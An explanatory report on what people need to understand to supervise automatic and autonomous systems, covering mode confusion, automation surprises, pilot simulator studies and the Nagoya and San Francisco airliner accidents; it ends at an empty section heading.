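# What people must understand to supervise automatic and autonomous systems

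## What does supervising an automatic system involve?

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, and operators of chemical plants and power stations do it for whole shifts. Drivers do it when their cars steer themselves along a motorway, and remote pilots do it with drones that fly pre-set routes. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning the operation, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

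All six depend on some knowledge of how the machine behaves. How much a person needs varies with their role in controlling it.

### In, on and out of the loop

In *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024), Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher who studies pilots and air traffic controllers, distinguishes three places a person can be in relation to a machine's control loop. A person is in the loop when controlling the machine directly, like someone driving a car with a manual gearbox through rush-hour traffic. A person is out of the loop when they have no control over the machine, or no feedback about what it is doing. Barshi's example is a coffee maker with a timer. The owner fills it with water and beans in the evening and wakes to the smell of coffee. Being on the loop lies between the two. The machine does the work, and the person only has to make sure it does what its designers intended, and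 take over if it fails.

Suppose someone had to supervise the coffee maker through the night. The machine would need to indicate its current condition, and the supervisor would need training in the exact sequence of conditions it passes through, when each change is due and what would prevent it. With that knowledge, the supervisor could set an alarm for just before each change, get up to check the machine and go back to bed. Without it, they would have to watch the machine constantly. The coffee maker is the same in both stories, but the person needs to know more about it in this one because they have to supervise it.

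The boundaries between the three are not sharp. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) treats the matter as one of degree and gives a nine-step scale. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. At the fifth it acts only if the person approves, at the sixth it allows a limited time for a veto, at the seventh it acts and then informs the person, and at the ninth it acts and ignores the person. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) notes that driving researchers also disagree on what "out of the loop" means. The paper's own definitions depend on whether the driver has physical control of the vehicle and how closely the driver has to monitor the situation.

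The usual reference for cars is the six-level scale in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). From Level 0 to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. Level 2 driver assistance combines steering with speed control, for instance by centring the car in its lane while adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the person is not driving while the feature is engaged but must drive when it requests this. The standard example is a system that takes over in traffic jams. Level 4 and 5 features never make this request. A person using driver assistance must therefore stay on the loop for the whole journey, but can leave it during automated driving, at Level 3 only until the next request. Barshi mentions Tesla drivers who have fallen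 asleep with lane centring and adaptive cruise control engaged, and so were out of the loop while using a system they had to supervise.

### States, modes and annunciations

A state is the condition a system is in at a given moment, and it determines how the system will respond to the next event. A mode is a named state, or group of states, in which the system behaves in a particular way. Even simple products have modes. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone watching a film presses "mute" when the telephone rings, but nothing happens. The remote is still in video mode, and nothing on it shows this.

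Their main example is the cruise control of an ordinary car. On a rainy night Asaf Degani, one of the two authors, set the cruise control at 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal to let the car coast down the ramp. The cruise control cut in when the speed fell just below 40, and the car jolted forward. He lost control of it as it ran into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

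Andre and Degani identify five states in this system. They differ in what happens when the driver's foot comes off the accelerator:

| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | What happens when the foot comes off |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car slows down |
| On, no speed set | Driver | The car slows down |
| On, speed stored, but disengaged by the brake | Driver | The car slows down |
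| Engaged, with the driver pressing the accelerator to go faster | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
| Engaged and active | Cruise control | The foot is already off; the car holds the set speed |

The cruise control was in the fourth state, but Degani behaved as if it were in one of the first three. This is mode confusion, which means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another, or misjudging what its mode implies. The jolt was an automation surprise, which occurs when a system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do what the supervisor expected. The change from the fourth state to the fifth is an indirect mode change, one that the system makes without a direct command from the person at that moment. Every other mode change in this cruise control follows at once when the driver presses a pedal or works a switch.

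According to Andre and Degani, a person needs three things to predict what a machine will do next: a complete and accurate model of its states and the transitions between them, a way of sensing the events that trigger a transition, and a record of its current state. Degani lacked the record, and he could not work out the state from the car's switches because they sat in the same position in the second state as in the fourth. Even a driver who knew the design perfectly could not have told the two apart by looking. Training alone is therefore not enough when a machine does not display its state, because the supervisor also has to remember that state.

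An annunciation is a signal that shows the supervisor the current mode or a change of mode. The *Flight guidance system* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires an airliner's cockpit to show the current mode, any armed mode (one that is waiting for a condition before it takes effect), and any transition or reversion. The position of a switch does not count as an indication. SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024) explains the usual solution, a row of abbreviations across the top of the main flight display. When an aircraft is holding a compass heading, the display might show HDG in green, for active, beside LOC in white or blue, for armed. LOC turns green when the aircraft meets the radio beam that leads to the runway. The pilot can see what the automation is doing and what it is about to do. Mode awareness means knowing both, along with what the mode implies, and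 even trained pilots with this display in front of them sometimes lose it.

### What the supervisor has in mind

Andre and Degani put knowledge of a system's states and transitions first. This knowledge is part of what psychologists call a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define a mental model as what lets people describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admit that this definition barely separates mental models from knowledge in general. They also found little reason to think such models are accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had called them messy and incomplete, and in each of four studies that inferred people's models from their control actions or predictions, the inferred model differed systematically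 from the real system.

Situation awareness is an understanding of what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It has to be updated from minute to minute, whereas a mental model lasts for years, and a person can have one without the other. Degani may well have understood cruise control thoroughly that night, but he was no longer aware that it was engaged.

How complete a supervisor's mental model can be depends on the kind of system. The coffee maker and the cruise control are automatic because they follow rules their designers specified, so a patient supervisor could in principle learn every state. An autonomous system chooses among actions in conditions that nobody fully specified in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies this distinction to drones in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). An automatic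 drone flies a route that the operator defined before take-off, and a remote pilot must be able to step in when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen events without a pilot.

Definitions of "autonomous" vary, though, in ways that affect supervision. SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025) gives two. The standards body ASTM International uses the word for a system with the ability and authority to work out a new course of action when it has no predefined plan. Guidance from the secretariat of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. A drone that replans its own route while a pilot stands ready to take over is autonomous only under the ASTM definition. Nobody could supervise an autonomous aircraft in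 flight under the ICAO definition, so the ASTM definition is the useful one for asking what supervisors must understand. Supervisors of a system that is autonomous in this sense are in a harder position than the supervisor of the coffee maker, because they cannot memorise a sequence of actions that the system has not yet worked out.

A machine can follow its rules correctly and still cause trouble if its picture of its surroundings is wrong. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, argue that this old danger grows as systems become more autonomous. Drawing on their work, Barshi asks designers to at least keep a powerful system from being silent if they cannot rule out that it will be wrong.

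### Why automation makes the job harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators need more skill as machines do more of the work. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and the operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The main one is taking over when the process has gone wrong. Meanwhile, the machine does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

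Bainbridge argued that operators lose both manual skill and knowledge when they do not use them. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching may handle the plant like a novice, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy corrections. People recall best what they use often, and they will not understand or remember much classroom theory unless they practise with it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack those skills.

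A sudden takeover also leaves no time to build up situation awareness. Operators of manually controlled plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators can't maintain that awareness by watching continuously, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. When a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

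Bainbridge bases her five-page argument on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and gives no figures for how fast skill decays. Rouse and Morris describe experimental support for the link between practice and monitoring. In a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens, people who had trained by controlling a system by hand later monitored it better than people who had trained by watching the automatic controller. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), the human factors researcher Mica Endsley said decades of research show that operators become less aware and less able to take over as automation grows more extensive and more reliable. But Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them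 to think.

The problem is also smaller when a process can shut itself down safely and cheaply. For systems that can't, such as an aircraft in flight, Bainbridge recommended some hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that no one has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

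### What a qualification contains

A qualification is the knowledge and skill a person must demonstrate before being allowed to operate or supervise a system. It usually has five parts, which correspond fairly closely to Bainbridge's points. The person must know the system and the rules for using it, and must have practised the skill, since theory alone does not last. A test checks both, and a requirement for recent experience guards against their decay. The qualification also limits what its holder may do. A pilot's type rating, for example, covers one type of aircraft. Some qualifications lack one or more of these parts. An ordinary car licence usually requires a theory test and a road test and covers only certain classes of vehicle, but in most countries a holder may still drive after twenty years away from it, because the licence does not require recent experience.

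A supervisor needs to know what the system does, what it does not do, and when its state changes. Degani's cruise control holds a set speed, as its name suggests. It does not slow down for a bend, and pressing the brake cancels it but pressing the accelerator does not. It takes over again when the car drops back to the set speed, a change of state that surprised a man who studied automation professionally.

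## How do trained people lose track of a system's state?

The cruise control that surprised Degani has five states. According to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height, and several of them are active at once. Pilots study these modes in training, and a display names the active ones, but pilots still lose track. Sometimes they miss a change of mode, or see the new mode's name but do not know what the aircraft will do next.

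### The right action for the wrong mode

The simplest failure is the mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Researchers first studied mode errors on simple devices such as word processors. The cognitive scientist Norman explained that designers can cause these errors by having people do the same task differently in different modes.

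*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a cockpit in which pilots enter both the rate and the angle of descent through the same small display. The display's mode determines which of the two a number means, and 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is only about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

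Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that the idea of mode error that fits a word processor is too narrow for newer machines. A word processor stays in its mode until someone presses a key, so a mode error on one takes an action, and the user usually sees the result quickly. Their main example of a newer machine was the flight management system, which stores an airliner's planned route and can steer the aircraft along it from take-off to landing. Once a pilot has switched it on, it can work through a long sequence of modes without further input. The pilot can then make a mode error by failing to step in when the aircraft enters an unsuitable mode, and the consequences may not show for a long time.

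### Three ways for a mode to change

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 5,000 feet and air traffic control clears it to climb to 10,000. The pilot turns a knob to set 10,000 in the altitude window of the autopilot's control panel, then presses a button for a climb mode. The mode changes immediately in response to the pilot's command. This kind of change is the easiest to follow, but a pilot can give a command by accident. Rosenkrans recounts a DC-9 captain's report that, at 34,000 feet, the first officer accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Light turbulence hid the slow climb from both pilots until an alert went off at 34,250 feet.

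By selecting 10,000 feet, the pilot also armed a second mode change. As the aircraft nears that height, the system switches from climb mode to altitude capture, which eases the aircraft into level flight, and then to altitude hold. The crew does nothing to trigger these changes at that moment, because the command came minutes earlier. The height at which capture begins depends on the aircraft's energy, so it differs from flight to flight, and the crew cannot set it.

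An armed mode change can also fail to happen. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a crew who selected a navigation mode that would engage only within 7.5 miles of the programmed track. The aircraft never came that close, so it stayed on its old heading, and the crew probably never realised that the mode had not engaged.

The third kind of change happens when the machine detects a condition or reaches a protection limit. Suppose the pilot has chosen a mode that holds a fixed rate of climb, and has set a rate the engines cannot sustain. The aircraft starts to lose airspeed. On the Boeing 737-300, the system then stops holding the requested rate and reverts to "level change" mode, which keeps the speed safe. The condition may also come from outside the aircraft. Another captain in Rosenkrans's article reported that the wake of an aircraft ahead had caused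 a 737-700 to drop out of the mode that was turning it to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course before a controller intervened.

Armed changes and condition-triggered changes are both indirect. A US Federal Aviation Administration team concluded in the 1996 report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* that crews are more likely to miss or misunderstand indirect changes.

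Altitude capture shows why a missed change matters. It is brief and requires nothing of the crew, so somebody suggested to the FAA team that cockpits could stop annunciating it. The team disagreed, because a new state can change how the aircraft responds to the crew's next action. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe describe such a case in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*. An aircraft is climbing, and the display has just begun to flash the abbreviation for capture when the controller assigns a new altitude, below the one the aircraft is passing through. The pilot sets the new altitude in the window, as normal. But the system is already in capture mode and no longer responds to the window, so the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off at any altitude.

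On the Airbus A320, the same action, selecting a lower altitude during capture, put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode that reduces the engines to idle and ignores programmed altitude limits. Sarter and Woods report that this contributed to a crash at Bangalore. In both cases the pilot made an ordinary mode error, but nobody had selected the mode at the time.

According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, surprises are most likely when a machine acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Flight crews then usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour instead of the display, for example when the plane flies past the point where it should have started to descend. That may leave little time to recover.

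Pilots' own accounts support this. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 reports from 2012 in a US safety database in which airline crews described being surprised by their automation. In 64% of these, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In 20%, air traffic controllers spotted the problem before the pilots did or at the same time. The database cannot show how common such surprises are, because it contains only events that someone chose to report.

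### What 737 pilots knew

In an experiment included in their 1993 report, Sarter and Woods tested what 20 volunteer airline pilots knew about the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had considerable experience of the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with computer displays. The other six were about to finish their training for it. Each pilot flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, while an instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems that they had seen in training or that pilots had described in an earlier survey. They asked most of their questions during quiet stretches.

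Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. The group did much worse in unusual situations.

Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake. This is incomplete because below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards take-off power, and it will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Only four pilots said at once that they would disconnect it, and one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose. When the experimenters asked the others directly about the autothrottle, three realised what they had missed. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, facts that people can recite but do not use when a situation calls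 for them.

The pilots were also poor at predicting the machine's next state. Only one of the 20 could give the full sequence of annunciations for the take-off run. Five knew the height at which the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, becomes available. Eight turned on the automatic approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft kept holding the altitude set in the window instead of descending.

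Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depend on this signal vanished from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Only about half could say how losing the signal would affect the aircraft.

The experiment shows that working airline pilots had gaps in their knowledge that normal flights had not revealed. One pilot told the experimenters afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The proportions reported above are not error rates for ordinary flying, because Sarter and Woods chose situations that would expose gaps, and the pilots described the abandoned take-off rather than carrying it out.

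### Where 747 pilots looked

The 1993 experiment could not show whether a pilot who missed something had failed to look at it. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens examined that question in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded their eye movements. The experimenters planted several events, including false annunciations, and tested the pilots' mental models afterwards.

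The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the mode annunciations. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes.

One event separated failing to look from failing to understand. In cruise, an airliner can fly in a mode that the display shows as VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed path and starts the descent at the calculated point. The experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT instead, in which it does not descend when it reaches that point. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report what the pilots did:

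| What the pilot did before the descent point | Pilots (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH | 4 |
| Looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation but took no action | 9 |
| Neither (apparently never looked at it) | 7 |

The largest group had the necessary information in front of them but did not act on it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. Across all the planted events, very few pilots who looked at a wrong annunciation corrected it.

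Mumaw and Billman caution that a person can look at something without taking it in. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people following the action in a video often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Some of the nine pilots may likewise have looked at the letters without registering them. Others may have read them correctly but not known what VNAV ALT does. We cannot tell which happened from eye movements alone, although the pilots' puzzlement afterwards suggests that a lack of knowledge was at least part of the problem.

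### How a correct model loses its conditions

People may have gaps like these because nobody taught them the missing rules. Researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado found that 289 rules governed the changes between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them, Aviation Today reports.

Denis Javaux, who studied pilots' awareness of modes, described how pilots can also lose track by learning a rule correctly and then forgetting part of it. In his account, experience simplifies a correct mental model because conditions that the pilot rarely encounters drop out of it. For example, when a pilot engages the 737's approach mode, the aircraft will start down only if the pilot has already selected a lower altitude. Suppose that on almost every approach the pilot has already done so for some other reason. A shorter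 rule, "engage the mode and the aircraft descends", then works day after day, and the pilot has no need to recall the condition until an approach on which the lower altitude hasn't been selected.

Sarter and Woods's results are consistent with this but do not establish it. Three of the eight pilots who forgot the altitude had not yet flown the aircraft in service, so long experience cannot explain their mistake. The other five were experienced, but no one recorded what they knew when they finished training.

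Experience also filled some gaps in pilots' knowledge. All six trainees failed to say what happens when a pilot asks for too steep a climb, but only five of the 14 experienced pilots did. Mauro and colleagues analysed usable answers from 178 airline pilots and found no reliable link between flying experience and the ability to explain automation surprises. Pilots with more experience of automation did slightly worse, but the difference could have been chance. If experience also opens new gaps, as Javaux's account allows, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

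Ordinary flying does little to expose the missing conditions. An airliner offers several ways to do most things, and pilots tend to become proficient in a few and seldom use the rest. Sarter and Woods suspected that this made the pilots they studied overconfident, because the problems in the simulator were more severe than pilots' survey answers had suggested.

### Eight factors in the cockpit

The FAA team listed eight factors that make it harder for crews to stay aware of modes, drawing on accident and incident reports and on discussions with pilots, airlines and manufacturers. ICAO repeated the list in 2023.

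| Factor | How it contributes |
|---|---|
| Weak or ambiguous annunciations | Small abbreviations compete with larger graphics for speed, attitude and altitude, and the same abbreviation can mean different behaviour in different situations |
| No agreed way to monitor modes | Older instruments had a standard scanning pattern; the newer displays have none |
| Indirect mode changes | The mode changes without any input or confirmation from the crew at that moment |
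| Different names and displays | "Open descent" on an Airbus A320 works in much the same way as "flight level change" on a Boeing |
| Different behaviour for the same purpose | Between two altitude limits, one aircraft descends in a straight line, while another stays level and then descends with its engines at idle |
| Too many modes | A crew can use at least five different modes for a descent |
| Complex controls, especially for vertical modes | The system may act differently from the way the crew would, and pilots find the controls unintuitive |
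| Conflicting information on the control panel | On some aircraft a button lights up when the pilot presses it, whether or not the mode has engaged |

The team did not rank these factors or estimate how much each one matters. But seven of them are in the aircraft's design, and only the lack of an agreed way to monitor modes mainly concerns what crews do. Some airlines have pilots call out every mode change, while others find this distracting.

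Altitude capture combines several of these factors. The mode change is indirect, and a brief abbreviation marks it. The same knob may also have different effects during capture on different aircraft types, so a reaction learned on one type may be wrong on another.

Manufacturers could in principle remove modes, but the FAA team found that every mode had some airline that wanted it, even though no airline it heard from on the subject used them all. Mumaw reports in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that interfaces on the newest airliners have changed little and that mode confusion still contributes to safety events. Money has also slowed redesign, because a manufacturer that changes the interface risks losing a common type rating with its older aircraft and faces higher training costs and more uncertainty over certification.

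### Strong, silent and wrong

In the altitude-capture cases, the machine follows its rules, but the pilot misunderstands its state. Dekker and Woods's *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* discusses a machine whose own model of its situation is wrong.

The words "strong" and "silent" in their title go back to Woods's earlier work with Sarter. In 1998, Sarter and Woods reported that pilots and instructors had described parts of cockpit automation as strong, sometimes silent and hard to direct when time was short. Strong automation can move the aircraft without the crew's prior approval, and silent automation gives the crew little sign that it is doing so. Either property is easier to cope with alone. The crew has a chance to stop a powerful system that signals what it is about to do, and a silent system that can move the controls only slightly does limited harm.

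The FAA team describes how the two combine when an autopilot covers up a fault. The autopilot compensates by moving the controls further and further, and nothing seems wrong until it can't move them any further or disconnects. This happened in 1985 after an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already out of balance. FAA guidance now suggests an alert, known to specialists as "bark before bite", before the autopilot reaches its limit.

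The third property, being wrong, creates a different problem. A system acting on wrong information about its surroundings may be in the mode its display shows and follow every rule for that mode, so even perfect mode awareness would not reveal the error. The supervisor also needs to know which data the mode relies on and have an independent way to check them. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what information each mode uses, such as whether it takes its altitude from the captain's radio altimeter. A more autonomous system can do more on the basis of wrong information before anyone intervenes.

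### Is it only inattention?

A sceptic could say that all of this is just inattention, since the annunciator shows the mode and a pilot who reads it will know what the aircraft is doing.

There is good evidence that attention matters. Mumaw and Billman cite an industry analysis of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost awareness of their aircraft's state. In all 18, the crew's attention had first moved away from the flight path. Rosenkrans reports Boeing research that found pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes on the annunciator, even though a green box briefly surrounds each new mode. Seven of the 20 pilots on the simulated 747 flight apparently never looked at the wrong mode.

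But inattention cannot explain the nine who did look, unless all of them failed to take in what they saw. Mauro and colleagues' study is a cleaner test because it used a questionnaire that described each situation in words. The pilots had no aircraft to fly and no display to overlook, so their failures cannot have come from looking in the wrong place. Of the 89 pilots who considered the altitude-capture case, 49% gave only sound explanations and 42% gave none. When the case depended on calculations inside the flight management computer, such as why an aircraft had missed an altitude limit on its way down, only 21% gave sound explanations throughout. Some of the pilots may have flown types that behave differently, and someone who cannot explain an event may still handle it well.

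In another simulator experiment, which Rosenkrans mentions, researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display indicated every change normally, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. This result alone does not show whether they missed the indications or misunderstood them.

Attention also depends on knowledge. Very little changes during much of a flight, so pilots do not need to watch the annunciator continuously. They need to predict when a change is due and look then, like the supervisor who sets an alarm for Barshi's coffee maker. A pilot who does not know when altitude capture begins has no particular reason to look up at that moment. Before the eye-tracking results were available, Mumaw wrote that knowledge of the system's behaviour has to guide monitoring.

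Pilots are also often busy with something else when a surprise occurs. More than half of the surprises in Trippe and Mauro's reports came during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. Pilots' own actions set off about two-thirds of the surprises whose cause was clear. In just over half of those cases, the pilots were trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control.

The display can delay even an attentive pilot in noticing a problem, as the vanished symbols did in the 737 experiment. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) watched pilots deal with disturbances to their flight path in a simulator. The design of the feedback delayed the pilots in noticing problems. They rarely tried to diagnose them, partly because they had little time and partly because they did not know enough about the system.

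Requiring pilots to check the annunciator more often would have given the seven who overlooked VNAV ALT a better chance of seeing it, but would have done little for any of the other nine who read it correctly and did not know that the aircraft would stay level.

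## Which gaps in understanding have led to accidents?

The pilots who did not know what VNAV ALT does were in a simulator, where they risked only a late descent. Similar gaps have contributed to real accidents, including two in the air and two at sea that have detailed official findings. Two pilots at Nagoya did not know what their autopilot would do if one of them pushed against it. A crew at San Francisco relied on an automatic throttle that was no longer controlling their speed. The officers of a cruise ship did not know that its navigation unit had changed state, and the sailors on a destroyer's bridge did not know which console was steering the ship.

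### An autopilot that trimmed against the pilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya from Taipei with the first officer flying by hand. At about 8:14 he accidentally triggered the "go lever", which commands a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed beside the runway 100 seconds later, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, describes those 100 seconds almost second by second.

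The pilot of an A300 can raise or lower the nose with the control wheel, which moves the elevators, flaps along the rear edge of the small wing at the tail. That small wing, the horizontal stabiliser, can also tilt as a whole to raise or lower the nose. It has about three times the area of the elevators, so tilting it by one degree has far more effect than moving them by one degree. The autopilot trims the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that the aircraft keeps to its path without constant pressure on the elevators.

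In go-around mode, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's elevator commands by pushing on the wheel, but this did not disconnect the autopilot or stop it from trimming. While the pilot held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot kept tilting the stabiliser nose-up to return to the climb.

The go lever put the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's flying, into go-around mode, but it did not engage the autopilot. Somebody engaged both autopilots 13 seconds later, and they took on the flight director's mode. The commission could not establish who engaged them. It thought the crew probably meant to select landing mode and have the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the glide path, the sloping line that leads to the runway.

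| Seconds after the go lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, thrust increases and the aircraft starts to rise above the glide path |
| 5 | The captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the lever |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode while the first officer is pushing the wheel forward |
| 15 | The stabiliser starts to move from 5.3 degrees nose-up |
| 32 | The stabiliser reaches 12.3 degrees, close to its limit |
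| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots at about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stays where it is |
| 52 | At 570 feet and 127 knots, a protection against stalling adds thrust, which pushes the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust again; the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 81 | The nose is 52.6 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft has probably stalled |
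| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The captain had read the mode display and told the first officer twice, 25 and 40 seconds after the lever was triggered, that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But the crew apparently did not know how to get out of that mode or what it would do while they stayed in it. To leave it, they had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, and pressing only the landing mode button had no effect. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred that the crew had pressed only that button. After the first officer disconnected the autopilots, he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

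The commission left open several explanations for why the crew kept pushing the wheel. The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or may have thought that the first officer had already left go-around mode. He had also flown Boeing 747s, and may have believed from that experience that he could override the autopilot by hand. The crew could have learned something similar from the A300 itself, because pilots were allowed to assist its autopilot by pushing or pulling the wheel while it was capturing the glide path. If the belief came from there, the crew remembered a correct rule without the condition that limited it, as in Javaux's account.

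The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed insufficient understanding of the mode change and the override as one of 12 factors. Airbus's manual warned of the hazard, but the commission found the manual's descriptions unclear. The go lever sat under the knob of the thrust lever, where a hand reducing thrust could catch it. No warning alerted the crew that the stabiliser was far out of position. The captain took over late, and the first officer did not report how hard he had to push the control column. Airbus had already offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough in go-around mode. It had classed the modification as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

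Both pilots met the airline's qualification requirements, and the first officer had more than 1,000 hours on the type. The commission asked for better training in functions that crews rarely use. It also wrote that routine training has limits in preparing people for such situations, and that Airbus should review the design to consider how people behave under stress. A stabiliser moving against the pilots' inputs was also a central factor in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

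### A throttle that stayed at idle

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and struck the seawall in front of the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

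The 777's autothrottle can move the thrust levers to keep a chosen speed. During the approach, the aircraft began a climb the crew had not expected, and the pilot flying pulled the levers back to idle to stop the climb. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. Despite its name, this mode leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not hold the speed.

The crew then came close to restoring speed control without knowing it. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode if both pilots' flight directors are off at the same time. Pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on, but NTSB investigators found that they did this on circling approaches, not on visual ones like this. Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention this practice. On this approach the pilot flying called for the flight director to be off,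 but the two switches were never off together, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

At about 500 feet, the aircraft sank through the correct glide path with its engines at idle. It was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, while a three-degree path at a normal approach speed requires roughly 700. The approach no longer met the criteria for continuing, but neither pilot made the callouts due at that height. At 90 feet, with the aircraft down to 110 knots, the monitoring pilot called "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward for a go-around, but it was too late for the engines to lift the aircraft clear.

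Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to watch the airspeed, as WGBH reported in *NTSB* (2014). But the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep them fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. The NTSB's probable cause included the accidental loss of speed control, the mismanaged descent, the poor monitoring of speed and the delay in going around. The agency named the complexity of the systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them as contributing factors.

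Ignorance of HOLD is not a complete explanation, and the NTSB did not treat it as one.

The display showed the airspeed throughout, so even a pilot who had never heard of the mode could have seen the speed fall and pushed the levers forward. The crew's mistaken belief mattered because it gave them less reason to check the airspeed.

### A position that was only an estimate

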